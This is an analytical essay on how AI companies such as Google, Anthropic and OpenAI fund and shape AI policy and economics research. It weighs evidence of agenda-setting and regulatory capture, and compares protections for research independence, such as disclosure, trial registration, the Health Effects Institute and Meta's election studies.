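NIST asked for public comments before and after it wrote its April 2024 drafts, so anyone can compare what companies requested with what changed between the drafts and the final versions. European committees keep tables that list each comment, the change it proposes and the committee's decision. But these tables usually name the national body that submitted the comment, and a company may have written it at an earlier meeting in its own country. To trace such comments to companies, a researcher would also need the national records.

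The American consortium has become harder to study from outside. Under the amended agreement, members may describe their participation only in a paragraph written by NIST. They may repost NIST's announcements but must submit any opinion article to NIST for clearance before publishing it. NIST has a fair reason to stop companies from advertising their membership as a government endorsement, but these rules would also discourage a university member from telling the public that the consortium had dropped a topic, or who had asked it to.

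## Company-funded research on AI policy and economics

AI companies fund research on policy and economics through their own programmes, separate from the pooled funds that support technical safety grants. Critics make three accusations, each of which needs different evidence: that governance research gets too little money, that companies choose the questions in the research they fund, and, most seriously, that company money biases the conclusions.

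### What companies pay for

In September 2023 Google launched the Digital Futures Project with a $20 million fund at Google.org, its charitable arm. In *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI*, Gosselink (2023) promised grants to think tanks and universities around the world. According to Executive Gov, the topics include AI's effects on global security, work and the economy, as well as governance structures that could encourage responsible development.

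The Verge Today's *Google cares about responsible ai too* lists the first ten recipients. They include the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an MIT group that studies the future of work, the free-market think tank R Street and the Leadership Conference Education Fund, a civil-rights group. Organisations this different seldom recommend the same law, so Google is unlikely to have chosen them all to support a single conclusion.

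Google announced another $15 million for a second group of recipients in *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*. The project has also funded non-profits in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. Google's *6 nonprofits shaping AI policy*, which announces those grants, mentions fairness, bias and misinformation. The technical safety funds mostly leave out these everyday harms.

Anthropic concentrates on economics. SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic initiative will fund research into the economic impact of AI* (2025) describes the June 2025 launch of Anthropic's Economic Futures Program, which offered academics grants of $10,000 to $50,000. Anthropic planned to make 20 to 50 of these grants, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, so the first awards could total at most $2.5 million. The company has since extended the programme to Britain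 and the rest of Europe, where it offers grants and Claude credits.

The programme may have become much larger. Enterprise DNA (2026), a company that sells data training, reports that on 22 July 2026 Anthropic published the agenda for a $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund, which is open to outside research organisations. If that figure is right, the fund is worth about a quarter as much as all the grants since 2005 in the public dataset of AI safety funding.

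These sums make it hard to argue that companies deprive governance research of money. The same dataset omits Google's first fund, which was larger than all the 2023 governance grants in the dataset combined. Google probably spread the money over several years, and some of it went to subjects that few people would call governance. Even so, anyone who relies on lists of safety grants will underestimate what companies spend on policy research.

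There could still be too little governance research. Leading companies publish few policy papers themselves, and a field can receive more money every year and still fall behind the technology it studies. But whether there is too little depends on a judgement about how much research the public needs, which can't be determined from company spending.

### Who picks the questions

Anthropic's own economists choose who wins its research awards, so the company has more control over them than over a pooled fund. Semafor reports that Anthropic's Sarah Heck suggested, as examples, studying AI's effect on gross domestic product, how quickly people adopt AI, and whether the labour market is already changing. Governments badly want answers to these questions, and the answers could hurt Anthropic's reputation.

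The suggestions leave out how the AI industry behaves. An economist could reasonably ask Anthropic to fund a study of how many hospitals use AI, but might hesitate to propose one on whether AI companies could raise their prices once hospitals depended on them.

The programme's schedule also favours questions that can be answered quickly. Anthropic asks recipients to present and share their findings within six months. That commits them to making results public, which is better than letting a company withhold them. But six months is too short to learn whether trainee accountants who rely on AI become worse accountants, though it is enough time to survey employers.

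Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, reports how people use Claude for work, and Anthropic promises regular public releases. The releases make new research possible, but they cover only one company's customers, and Anthropic chooses which details to include. For example, researchers can use the index to study whether AI is widening the gap between rich and poor regions only if it breaks down use by region.

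Anthropic also organises forums where researchers and officials develop policy proposals. It therefore supplies data, pays people to analyse them and invites the audience. A question that Anthropic finds uninteresting could be left out at all three stages, even if nobody distorts a result.

### The case of "Frontier AI Regulation"

Company staff also write policy research. One of the most influential examples is *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), which has 24 authors. At least six of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Under fractional counting, which splits credit equally among authors, the three companies would get about a quarter of the credit.

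The paper concerns "frontier" models, which it defines as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Anderljung and colleagues argued that such models are hard to regulate for three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and the abilities can spread to other people. They called voluntary action by companies a first step and said that governments would have to do more. Several of their proposals resemble later rules:

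| Proposal in 2023 | Similar rule |
|---|---|
| Developers report to the government on frontier models | President Biden's order of October 2023 required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ calculations |
| Developers assess the risks before release | The EU's AI Act makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them and reduce serious risks |
| Outsiders examine the models | The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models |
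| Developers monitor models after release and respond to problems | The AI Act and a 2025 California law require reports of serious incidents |
| Developers may need a licence | None of these rules requires one |

European lawmakers were already debating duties for general-purpose models when the paper appeared, and the White House was negotiating voluntary commitments with AI companies that same month, so the rules' resemblance to the paper doesn't prove that the paper produced them. The paper probably helped most by giving officials a shared vocabulary. Later in July, four companies also used the word "frontier" when they founded the Frontier Model Forum.

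Licensing drew the most criticism because it can protect established companies. If holding a licence cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. In the classic economic theory of regulatory capture, established companies ask for strict rules for this reason. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials know much less than the companies.

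But a start-up with $20 million could not train a frontier model. Under the paper's definition, the licence would apply mainly to the authors' own employers and a few rivals, and a regulator could use it to delay their products. An economist interviewed in 2024 said that worries about regulatory barriers don't apply to training runs that cost a billion dollars. The objection is stronger for developers who release their models for anyone to download, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model after release, however much money they have.

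*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator. It argues that large technology firms have more often exploited existing rules than sought new ones, and so doubts the common claim that they seek regulation to keep out competitors. It expects lawyers, schools, banks and media companies to put pressure on an AI regulator too, because AI threatens their business.

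The companies' later behaviour suggests that their staff had not simply written what their employers wanted. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and undergo outside audits. OpenAI and Google opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

A company can gain an advantage from a rule that binds it. A former congressional staffer suggested in 2024 that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, because their competitors would then have to spend money to catch up. OpenAI already tested its models before release, so a law requiring this would have cost it little extra. On this reading, the proposals could be both good for the public and convenient for the authors' employers.

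The paper's choice of subject is better evidence about the research agenda than its stance on licensing is. It frames AI regulation as a response to severe dangers from the most capable models and does not address biased hiring software or companion chatbots. Company staff helped choose that emphasis, as did outside researchers who had worried about catastrophe for years, and readers can't tell from the paper which group had more influence.

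### What policy experts reported

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed the economist, the staffer and other experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a charitable foundation. Four of the 17 were with Europeans. No interviewee came from a company that develops general-purpose AI.

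Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. A bad policy that companies had nothing to do with is not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good one. They asked the experts which channels of influence mattered most in AI policy:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider |
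| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and host events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence academics and think tanks, who then influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Companies release helpful facts and withhold others |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' expertise or fame |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the press coverage that officials see |

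The experts' account of academic capture closely matches industrial selection. One described companies supporting people whose sincere beliefs already suit them, "rather than paying them to change their view". Companies can do this with advisory posts, endowed professorships or money that frees an academic from teaching. Another expert thought that academics who depend on companies' computers end up doing research that is useful to those companies.

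Agenda-setting can also move policy research towards technical questions. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over engineering details because they know them best, and compared arguing with them to debating the military over its own statistics. A British expert worried that this turns a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into one for specialists. If officials mostly want to know how to test a model, researchers who hope to influence them have a reason to study testing, and trade unions and patients' groups have less to contribute.

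Like Silva, one expert feared that companies' voluntary safety policies would set the agenda, in this case for regulation. Governance researchers would then spend their time improving the companies' proposals instead of comparing them with quite different ones.

The counts overstate how often the experts raised these subjects unprompted, because the interviewer first showed them a table of possible channels. The figure of 10 interviews out of 17 also doesn't measure how many academics have been influenced. Most of the experts didn't think American AI policy had been captured at the time, though many were uneasy about the industry's influence.

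Most of them expected capture to produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is what critics of licensing fear. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Funding research on possible rules would fit that pattern, because a company can look constructive this way without accepting any particular law.

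### What "narrative capture" counts

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), led by Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin, lists 27 ways in which companies can influence regulation and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The University of Edinburgh's account of how AI companies influence laws, which is based on this study, makes the measurement seem broader and more systematic than it was.

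Twenty-five of the articles came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing stories about AI regulation. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods around AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Birhane and colleagues picked these 75 from more than 24,000 search results by filtering for quality, key words and relevance. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles but only 3% of those from Reuters. The movement of people between government and industry appeared in 24% of the forum's articles and 5% of those from Reuters.

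The University of Edinburgh's press release names "narrative capture" as one of the most common methods and defines it as attempts to influence officials' decisions. In the study, that definition belongs to a different category, which covers lobbying, private meetings, political donations and economic threats. The category about narratives covers ten other methods, including advertising campaigns, exaggerated claims about AI, playing down harm, and governments repeating the industry's arguments. The researchers found at least one of these ten in 55 articles.

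They separately recorded the arguments that people used to justify companies' influence, and found some in 49 articles:

- regulation stifles innovation (16 articles)
- regulation is unnecessary or excessive "red tape" (15)
- rules would make a country or its companies less competitive (12)
- existing rules are unclear or inconsistent (7).

Finding an argument in an article doesn't show that a company put it there. A minister who says that regulation slows innovation may have heard this from a lobbyist or may have already believed it. In either case, the study can count the statement as a government adopting the industry's framing.

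The two researchers who coded each article also disagreed often. Working independently, they at first chose exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. That improves the final list, but another pair of researchers might well have reached a different one.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any of the 27 methods they list changed a law. Their study is more useful as a catalogue, but only one of the methods is paying for outside research or education, so it offers little evidence about research agendas.

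They presented the study at FAccT, a conference they criticise for taking sponsorship from large technology companies. The sponsorship evidently did not stop the conference's reviewers from accepting a paper that calls the industry's influence an emergency, which is a small piece of evidence about that influence.

### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI does much of its economic research in-house, so its managers can influence both what the economists study and what they publish. Complaints about publishing go back to at least October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned. Brundage, an author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, had led OpenAI's work on preparing for very capable AI. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that one reason was to have more freedom to publish, though he still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI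 was disbanding Brundage's team. The team's economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji.

OpenAI economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September 2025. According to a WIRED report relayed in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his farewell message described a team torn between serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left. Gizmodo reported that WIRED's sources said the company had become more guarded about unfavourable findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. Cunningham now works at METR.

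OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson described the team's work as rigorous analysis of AI's benefits and the disruption it may cause. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems, because it is putting the technology into the world.

OpenAI was still publishing some economics. In the month that Cunningham left, the team released *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Cunningham and Chatterji wrote with several colleagues. They estimated from users' first names that most early users were men but that this gap had closed by mid-2025. The result was informative and also good news for OpenAI.

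More detailed allegations followed in April 2026. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, summarises a *New York Times* article by Jasmine Sun, whose anonymous sources said that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had killed or sidelined five research projects. They concerned:

- AI's effects on the environment
- the gender gap in ChatGPT use
- differences in use between cities and the countryside
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
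- long-run economic forecasts.

Lehane did not deny setting some subjects aside and told Sun that OpenAI wanted "applied physics, not theoretical physics". That preference is a fair reason to avoid long-run forecasts about a product only a few years old, as Saunders accepts, but a poor reason to drop the two studies of who uses ChatGPT, which would mostly have required OpenAI to count its own users.

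Sun's sources also described a rule against publishing research on a problem until the company had a solution. Kwon's message to staff was similar but milder. Such a rule would delay research on the harms that are hardest to fix, though outsiders might find a remedy sooner if they knew about the problem.

"Killed or sidelined" could mean that OpenAI stopped a project early or finished it and withheld the results. Saunders thinks OpenAI had already produced some long-run forecasts, but Sun's account leaves the state of the other projects unclear.

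A few weeks before Sun's article, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, a 32-hour working week and automatic support for workers if AI destroys enough jobs. Saunders points out that the missing studies would have helped people judge whether such remedies fit the problem. Lawmakers increasingly depend on companies for this kind of evidence. Saunders cites Stanford figures showing that industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI tripled to 37% over a decade, while the academic share fell to 15%.

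Anthropic has similar commercial reasons to keep quiet but has published some unwelcome results. In one of its experiments, junior engineers who used its coding tool were not much faster and understood their work less well. Saunders notes that publishing bad news is also part of Anthropic's brand. Still, the contrast suggests that a company's managers decide how much of its research the public sees, and that companies under similar commercial pressure can choose differently.

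### Whether company money biases the conclusions

The allegations against OpenAI are the best evidence that a company has made research on AI's economic effects look more favourable than it should. Several people made them over more than a year, and Lehane confirmed part of what they said. But the allegations concern what OpenAI released, and none of the former staff has publicly shown that the company made anyone change a result.

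Accurate statements can also mislead. In mid-2026 Chatterji told a European Central Bank conference that software development jobs had not fallen as many people expected, according to Yang's Chinese news report *AI会带来失业？* ("Will AI cause unemployment?"). Saunders cites Stanford research that found employment among developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped 20% from its 2022 peak. Both can be true if older developers kept their jobs or found new ones. An official who heard only about total employment would see little reason to help young people who can't find a first job.

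There is much less evidence about the outsiders whom companies fund. Google's recipients disagree with one another about regulation, and nobody seems to have compared their conclusions with those of similar organisations that took no company money. Barnes and Bero made that comparison for reviews of passive smoking. Without a similar comparison for AI policy, the claim that grants influence recipients' conclusions is a suspicion based on other industries.

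The comparison would be feasible. Readers who did not know who funded each policy paper could sort the papers by whether they recommend binding rules on AI companies. If 50% of the unfunded papers and 30% of the funded ones did, about 90 papers in each group would usually be enough to detect this difference. The readers should also sort papers that the same think tanks published before 2023, since Google may have picked organisations that already preferred voluntary measures.

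The evidence is strongest for the accusation that companies influence which questions policy researchers and economists study. Anthropic selects projects itself and controls the usage data, and OpenAI's policy chief has set aside whole subjects. Influence over academics and think tanks also came up in 10 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews. But nobody has shown that economists dropped other work to take the companies' money, and many would probably be studying AI and jobs anyway.

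## Rules meant to keep sponsored research independent

Scientists in other fields have tried to limit sponsors' influence by making researchers disclose their ties, registering studies before they begin, and putting an independent body between the sponsor and the researchers. Most of these rules protect a study's findings better than they protect the choice of its question.

### Disclosure of ties

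Journals ask authors to declare money, jobs and other interests that could affect their judgement. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, tested how well this works. They collected 295 papers about social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for each author's grants from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, jobs at those companies, and papers written with their staff. They counted a tie only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

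| Type of tie | Share of papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Authors formally declared a competing interest | 13% | 10% to 17% |
| A reader could find a tie somewhere in the paper | 20% | 15% to 25% |
| Public records or the paper showed that an author had a tie | 49% | 43% to 55% |
| An author, editor or reviewer probably had a tie | 80% | 74% to 85% |

Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie within the journal's disclosure period. Disclosure had not clearly improved over time.

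The last row adds editors and reviewers. Eighty academics had edited 167 of the papers, and about a third of them had ties, which none of the papers disclosed. Most reviewers are anonymous, but 82 had agreed to let the journals name them, and 30% of those had ties. If every paper has two reviewers and each has a 30% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one has a tie is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. So even a paper with independent authors and an independent editor would have about an even chance of a reviewer with ties. The reviewer figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because few reviewers agreed to be named and those who did may not be typical.

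The search found company ties in half the papers, but the most common tie was an earlier paper written with company staff, so companies didn't necessarily pay for half the research. Someone who once wrote with a Microsoft employee and later studied Twitter would count as having a tie. The search missed many other ties, including shares, consulting and unannounced gifts. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with editors' CVs, the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They haven't released their data, because it would identify individuals, so other researchers can't easily check the ties they found.

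Ties were concentrated among a few prominent people. Only 21% of authors had one, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie, so editors would have had few experienced, independent reviewers to ask. Editors with ties handled papers by their own current or recent co-authors in 11% of cases, while no independent editor in the sample did so.

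### Disclosure and the choice of questions

Industry ties also varied by subject. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five topics, three of which had close to the average share of papers with ties. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm caused by the platforms themselves. There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics, but they received about half as many citations each.

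The data can't show whether companies changed these researchers' topics or picked people who already studied users rather than platforms. In either case, if every author had declared every tie, readers would have known which papers to treat with caution, but the mix of topics would have been the same.

Disclosure can help indirectly if public funders use it to discount industry-funded work, as the more successful agency in Holman and Bruner's simulation did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also want independent researchers to state exactly which ties they lack, instead of using a standard sentence declaring no competing interests. Their own declaration is detailed enough to include a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018 on which one of them was listed but received no money, and conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for.

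The main AI conferences differ in how much they ask authors to disclose about funding and conflicts of interest. Since 2020, NeurIPS has required authors to declare both the funding for a paper and related financial interests outside it. In 2025, ICLR invited authors to discuss sponsorship and conflicts of interest in an optional ethics statement. ICML told authors that they should usually thank their funders once a paper was accepted, but its template had no separate section for competing interests. A professor who has a public grant for a study of deception and also earns consulting fees from an AI company would have to declare both at NeurIPS, while readers at the other two conferences might learn only about the grant.

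Conferences check reviewers' employers and recent co-authors to keep people from judging their colleagues' work. Those checks might not catch a reviewer and an author who have separate grants from the same company. Researchers also publish much AI safety work on preprint servers or company websites, where conference rules don't apply.

### Registering studies in advance

Drug companies could once run several trials of a drug and publish only the favorable ones, or change a trial's main outcome after seeing the data. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced they would publish new trials only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law required many sponsors to post their results in a public database.

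In a 2022 paper, Erick Turner and colleagues measured how reporting of antidepressant trials had changed. They compared journal articles with the files of the Food and Drug Administration, which receives trial results whether or not a company publishes them. Among trials that regulators had not judged positive, journals accurately reported only 11% for older antidepressants and 47% for newer ones. That is a large improvement in companies' own research, though the newer figure rests on only 15 trials, and more than half of those were still unpublished or presented as successes.

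Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied 55 large heart disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Registration may explain much of the drop, because researchers could no longer quietly pick a more favourable outcome. But ordinary medical care had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Because the trials were publicly funded, the result also suggests that researchers report selectively for reasons other than pleasing a company.

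Registration works only if someone checks the published results against the registered plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the researchers' original plans. Only nine had reported their outcomes as planned. In the others, researchers had left out hundreds of outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

A similar register for AI evaluations would expose some selective publishing. If a company registered ten tests of a model and published four, outsiders could ask about the other six. Such a register might also have shown how far OpenAI had got with the five economic projects that its policy chief reportedly cancelled or sidelined.

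Registration would do less about a test whose design favours the company. In their earlier article on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that social media companies can try out many designs in private before registering one. Suppose a company tries 20 ways of measuring whether its chatbot makes people lonely, and the chatbot looks harmless in one of them. A lucky result would probably disappear when the company repeated the study under a registered plan, but a result from a questionnaire that misses loneliness would appear again, and the registration would make it look more trustworthy.

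A company also can't register a study it has decided not to do. Still, a complete register would make gaps easier to see. A public funder could notice, for example, that nobody was planning to study teenagers' dependence on chatbots, and fund a study.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit, studies how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers set it up in 1980 and have traditionally shared its core costs equally. Their interests differ, because vehicle makers can lose money if the EPA tightens pollution limits, while the agency needs evidence that will survive a challenge from industry.

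The institute's staff and scientists set research priorities after consulting the sponsors and others. A research committee of outside scientists then invites proposals, recommends which to fund and oversees the work. When a study is finished, a different group of scientists reviews it, and the institute publishes their comments with the report. These reviewers had no part in choosing the study, so they have less reason to defend it. The institute publishes both welcome and unwelcome results and doesn't recommend policies.

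The best-known test of this arrangement began in 1997, when the EPA set limits on fine particles in the air. The agency had relied partly on two large studies that linked such particles to early death, one by Harvard researchers and one using data from the American Cancer Society. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the underlying data. The researchers did not want to release it because they had promised participants confidentiality, so the institute arranged for a separate team to examine the data privately.

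The team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, first checked the records for errors and reproduced the original calculations. It then tested whether the link would disappear under many other statistical models, and found that it did not. The Harvard researchers had estimated that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six cities than in the least polluted, and the new team estimated 28%. For the cancer society's data, the original estimate was 17% and the new one 18%. Krewski's team also found that the link was weaker among better-educated people, and that sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths too, so fine particles might not have been the only cause.

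Vehicle makers had helped pay for a study that strengthened the case for regulating pollution. This is good evidence that arm's-length funding can protect research that reaches an unwelcome answer, though one famous case doesn't prove that it always does. The AI Evaluator Forum asked for the same protection in its letter, which called for evaluators' funding to continue after an unwelcome result.

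The re-analysis is weaker evidence about the choice of questions, because regulators had already used the two studies and industry had its own reasons to want them checked. But the institute does have an advantage in setting priorities, since a public agency with different interests pays as much as the companies do. Only tobacco companies paid for the Center for Indoor Air Research, and its scientific reviewers mostly funded work on pollutants other than tobacco smoke.

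Among the AI funds, the Alignment Project comes closest to the Health Effects Institute's model, since a government institute selects the grant recipients. But it funds research on how to make AI systems behave as intended. An AI fund based on the model would also need to cover the effects of AI products on people. Its researchers would need data that only the companies hold, whereas the Health Effects Institute was able to get its data from a university and a charity.

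### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta's research with outside academics on the 2020 American election tested whether researchers can be independent when a company holds the data. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the outside team. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company and had final control over the content of the papers. The researchers also registered their plans in advance, and published the first four papers in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

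In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the feed that Meta's algorithm chose for some Facebook and Instagram users with one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, the new feed changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms. It did not measurably change their political attitudes or make them less polarised.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project as an independent observer. He wrote in *Science* when the first papers came out that the research was trustworthy, but he described the academics' freedom as "independence by permission" and did not think the project should be a model for others. The academics depended on Meta's staff to work with the raw data, and those staff knew far more about what the company had recorded. A researcher with final say over a paper could therefore still miss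 a better question because they didn't know the data for it existed.

The project's experimental design also limited what it could find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that harms such as depression and extremism may build up over years of use, so taking people off a platform for a few weeks is unlikely to reverse them. People who leave are also still exposed to the platform's effects through those around them who use it. Even an honest experiment of this kind can therefore show little effect when the platform has changed a whole society.

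The later dispute over Meta's algorithm was about the temporary measures against harmful content that Meta introduced during the feed experiment. The academics could not control these measures. In 2024, also in *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed that the measures had reduced the misinformation seen by people who kept the usual feed. Those people were the comparison group, so the measures could make Meta's normal algorithm look better than it was.

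Suppose untrustworthy stories normally make up 4% of the algorithm's feed and 3.5% of a chronological feed. If emergency measures cut the algorithm's share to 2.5% during the study, the researchers would correctly report that people saw fewer untrustworthy stories with the algorithm, but a reader would be wrong to assume this was true all year.

Meta had announced temporary steps against election misinformation in November 2020, so it can fairly say that it did not keep the measures secret. But the paper should still have explained them, because readers would need that information to interpret the comparison. The criticism shows that researchers' control over the text isn't enough to keep a study independent when the sponsor can change the product, though it doesn't show that the finding on political attitudes was wrong. An agreement for a study of a chatbot could require the company to give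 researchers a dated list of every relevant update and let them publish it.

### The child-safety research network

In November 2026 OpenAI promised $2 million to a scientific network that studies AI and children. The network belongs to the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI, whose members include governments, UN agencies, technology companies and civil society groups, according to Global Issues' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026). France, Spain, Kenya and Australia co-chair the coalition. Élysée's *Lancement de la feuille de route de la coalition pour les droits* (2026) reports that 26 countries and eight UN bodies support its work plan.

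Harm to children is very different from the subjects the large safety funds support, and it is commercially awkward for a company that runs a popular chatbot. OpenAI's contribution is much smaller than what it gave the Alignment Project, but it counts against the claim that AI companies never fund outside research on everyday harms.

OpenAI also signed a charter that covers the network's research, which the French presidency published as *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026). The charter has a section on independent research and annexes on organising the programme, evaluating AI systems and communicating results. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and negative or inconclusive findings will be published. These commitments are valuable protections against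 the selective publishing that registration was meant to stop in medicine.

Both protections apply after someone has chosen a research question. OpenAI says its money will support "shared measurement work", meaning tools that researchers can use to assess AI's risks and opportunities for children. That settles part of the agenda. Good tools could help many researchers, including critics of OpenAI, and without them it's hard to compare studies. But what the tools measure also affects what people later notice. A test of whether a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice could be ready in months. Measuring whether children gradually stop confiding in their friends would take much longer, and the results might mean changing the product's basic design.

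OpenAI has an interest in the results beyond its products. In the same announcement, it says it looks forward to working with European policymakers on the planned EU Kids Act. Lawmakers will find it easier to write rules about harms that researchers can measure, so the first tools could influence the law as well as later research.

OpenAI did not say who would choose the projects. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, it also named no research teams and gave no timetable or division of the money. Who chooses the projects matters more here than in a fund run by a single public body, because the coalition includes technology companies as well as governments and charities. If scientists without company ties write the calls for proposals, the network could resemble the Health Effects Institute. If companies help write them, or decide which projects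 their own money supports, they could leave out awkward subjects without interfering with anyone's conclusions.

Children might also propose research questions. Under the coalition's founding declaration, they have a right to influence how companies build AI, and members have promised to include children's views in the design and oversight of AI systems. If members extended that promise to research priorities, children could suggest subjects that neither companies nor academics would have raised.

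In its announcement, OpenAI offers the network money but no access to records of how children use ChatGPT. A team could write an excellent questionnaire on dependence and still be unable to check the answers against those records.
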